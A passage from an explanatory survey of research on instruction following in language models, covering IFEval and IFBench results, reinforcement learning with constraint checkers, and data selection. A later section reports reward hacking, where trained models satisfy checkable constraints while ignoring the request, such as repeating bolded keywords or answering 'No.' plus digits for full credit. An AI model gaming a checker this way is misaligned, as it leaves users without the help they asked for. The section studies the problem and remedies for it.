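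That conclusion is less secure than it sounds because the labels "format" and "style" are broad enough to include requirements that IFEval lists under other names, such as punctuation or letter case. Tülu 3's developers had also generated tuning data for precise instruction following, so this training may have revived a skill the model had already been trained in.

An ablation in the same study provides better evidence. When Peng and colleagues rewarded only the constraints that QwQ-32B judged, and ignored length, format and keywords, the IFEval score still rose to 76.2%. IFEval contains only program-checkable constraints, so the gain of nearly eight points came from rewarding other kinds of constraint. The model may have become more attentive to whatever the prompt asks for, as the stated-aim account predicts, or it may just have become better at using what it had practised before.

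Peng and colleagues found that, before training, the two models solved over 20% more of IFEval with 64 attempts per prompt than with one. This supports the view that many failures occur on constraints the models are able to satisfy, although luck also plays a part. A model that satisfies a constraint by accident 5% of the time has a 96% chance of doing so at least once in 64 attempts.

Scores on new constraints can rise without training on constraints. Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, trained Qwen3-8B-Base only on maths problems, rewarding correct final answers. The model's average success on IFBench rose by 3.2 points, but the share of prompts it solved at least once in 32 attempts fell by 6.7 points. It had become more reliable on some prompts and had stopped solving others. A higher average on new constraints therefore doesn't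 necessarily mean that a model can follow more kinds of instruction.

### A selected tenth of the tuning data

Ordinary instruction tuning on less data can improve knowledge scores while harming performance on constraints. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, selected a tenth of two instruction datasets, Alpaca-GPT4 and WizardLM. They placed each candidate in a prompt as a solved example and measured how much it helped a model predict the answers to five related instructions. They kept the most helpful candidates, skipping any too similar to those already chosen.

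Llama 3.1 8B scored higher when trained on the selected tenth of Alpaca-GPT4 than on the full dataset, both on MMLU (63.45% to 61.81%) and on the science questions of ARC-Challenge (58.98% to 52.99%). On IFEval, it scored higher with the full dataset (48.83% to 42.37%). In the other three combinations of model and dataset, training on the full dataset also gave a higher IFEval score than the selected tenth or any of four other selection methods.

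Han and Huang suggest that following instructions depends more on broad coverage than on example quality. Like the gains from adding more training tasks, this would fit either account. Every model went through its data three times, so the model trained on the full dataset also took ten times as many training steps as the one trained on the selected tenth. Testing a model trained on a random tenth on IFEval would have helped to show whether the selection discarded useful constraints or whether any tenth was too small.

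The result limits what the experiments by Hewitt and colleagues can show. In those experiments, very little tuning was enough to produce answers that a judge liked, but a model can converse well without satisfying exact constraints.

### Scores in 2026

IFBench scores have risen quickly. Grok 4.3 leads Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* listing with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. These scores are about as high as the IFEval scores that Pyatkin and colleagues described in 2025 as saturated.

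The gap between IFEval and IFBench scores has narrowed but not closed. LLM Stats lists Qwen3.5-27B at 95.0% on IFEval and 76.5% on IFBench. That difference is 18.5 points, compared with 53.5 for Tülu 3 8B a year earlier. Some of the remaining difference may reflect harder constraints in IFBench.

Part of the progress may come from practice on similar constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues released IFTrain together with IFBench, and at least one developer has used constraints from it. The training data of Nemotron-Cascade 2, an open model with 30 billion parameters, include "count_increment_word", a constraint type on the IFTrain list. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* that the model scored 82.9% on IFBench. But Nemotron-3-Nano, built from the same base model and trained on the same constraint data, scored 71.5%, so the choice of constraints cannot explain the whole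 result.

Yang and colleagues trained Nemotron-Cascade 2 to follow constraints only in thinking mode and found that this gave higher accuracy on such tests. This is to be expected if execution is the main difficulty, because a model that thinks first can draft an answer, count its words and correct it. When a company doesn't disclose a model's training data, outsiders can't tell how much of a high score comes from better execution and how much from practice on IFTrain or something similar.

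### Satisfying the constraint but not the request

A checker tests only whether the response meets the constraint. In one example from Pyatkin and colleagues, a user asked how a flower shop should price its pots and required certain keywords, a minimum length and highlighted sections. The trained model repeated the keywords in bold over and over and never solved the pricing problem. Training also lowered Tülu's score on AlpacaEval, the test of everyday requests, from 33.5% to 21.3%.

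The researchers then gave the full reward only if a second model also rated the response highly. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6%, but the IFBench score reached only 30%, compared with 44.6% for training with the checker alone. This run was shorter and used half as many responses per prompt, so the comparison is rough. Even so, some of the original gain on new constraints probably came from the model neglecting the request.

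Leading models also satisfy constraints at the expense of answering the request well. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, had three language models grade how well IFBench responses answered the underlying request. Models that satisfied more constraints tended to give worse answers. When DeepSeek V4 Pro had to include exactly five numbers in an explanation, it wrote "No." and the digits 0 to 4. The checker gave this full credit, but the judges gave it 2 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer to the same request without the constraint.

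Yoon and colleagues explain the problem with Bayes' rule. For a request *x* and a constraint *c*, the probability of a good response *y* is

p(y | x, c) ∝ p(c | y, x) · p(y | x).

The checker represents the first factor, whether *y* satisfies *c*, but the reward includes nothing for the second, whether *y* is a likely response to *x*. In five experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, checker-only training raised the average IFBench score from 26.98% to 44.93%, while answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

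Their remedy, CALIF, adds a bonus when a response's probability given the request alone is about the same as that of the model's responses before this training. It raised the IFBench score less, to 34.64%, but kept quality at 4.59. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a stricter rule for another recent model. A response earns a reward only if it passes the checker and a judge finds that it addresses the request.

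Other benchmarks now include both constraints that a program checks and constraints that a language model judges. In *ComplexIF* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the program-checked constraints and Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the model-judged ones.

Yoon and colleagues also tested their models on three benchmarks that use written grading criteria instead of relying only on checkers. Checker-only training improved on the starting models in 14 of 45 comparisons, while CALIF did so in 40. So checker-only training taught the models to satisfy new constraints that a program can check, but it usually did not help them follow other kinds of instructions. This fits the nearby-task account better, although CALIF's results show that training on the same constraints can transfer more widely when the reward also protects the answer.
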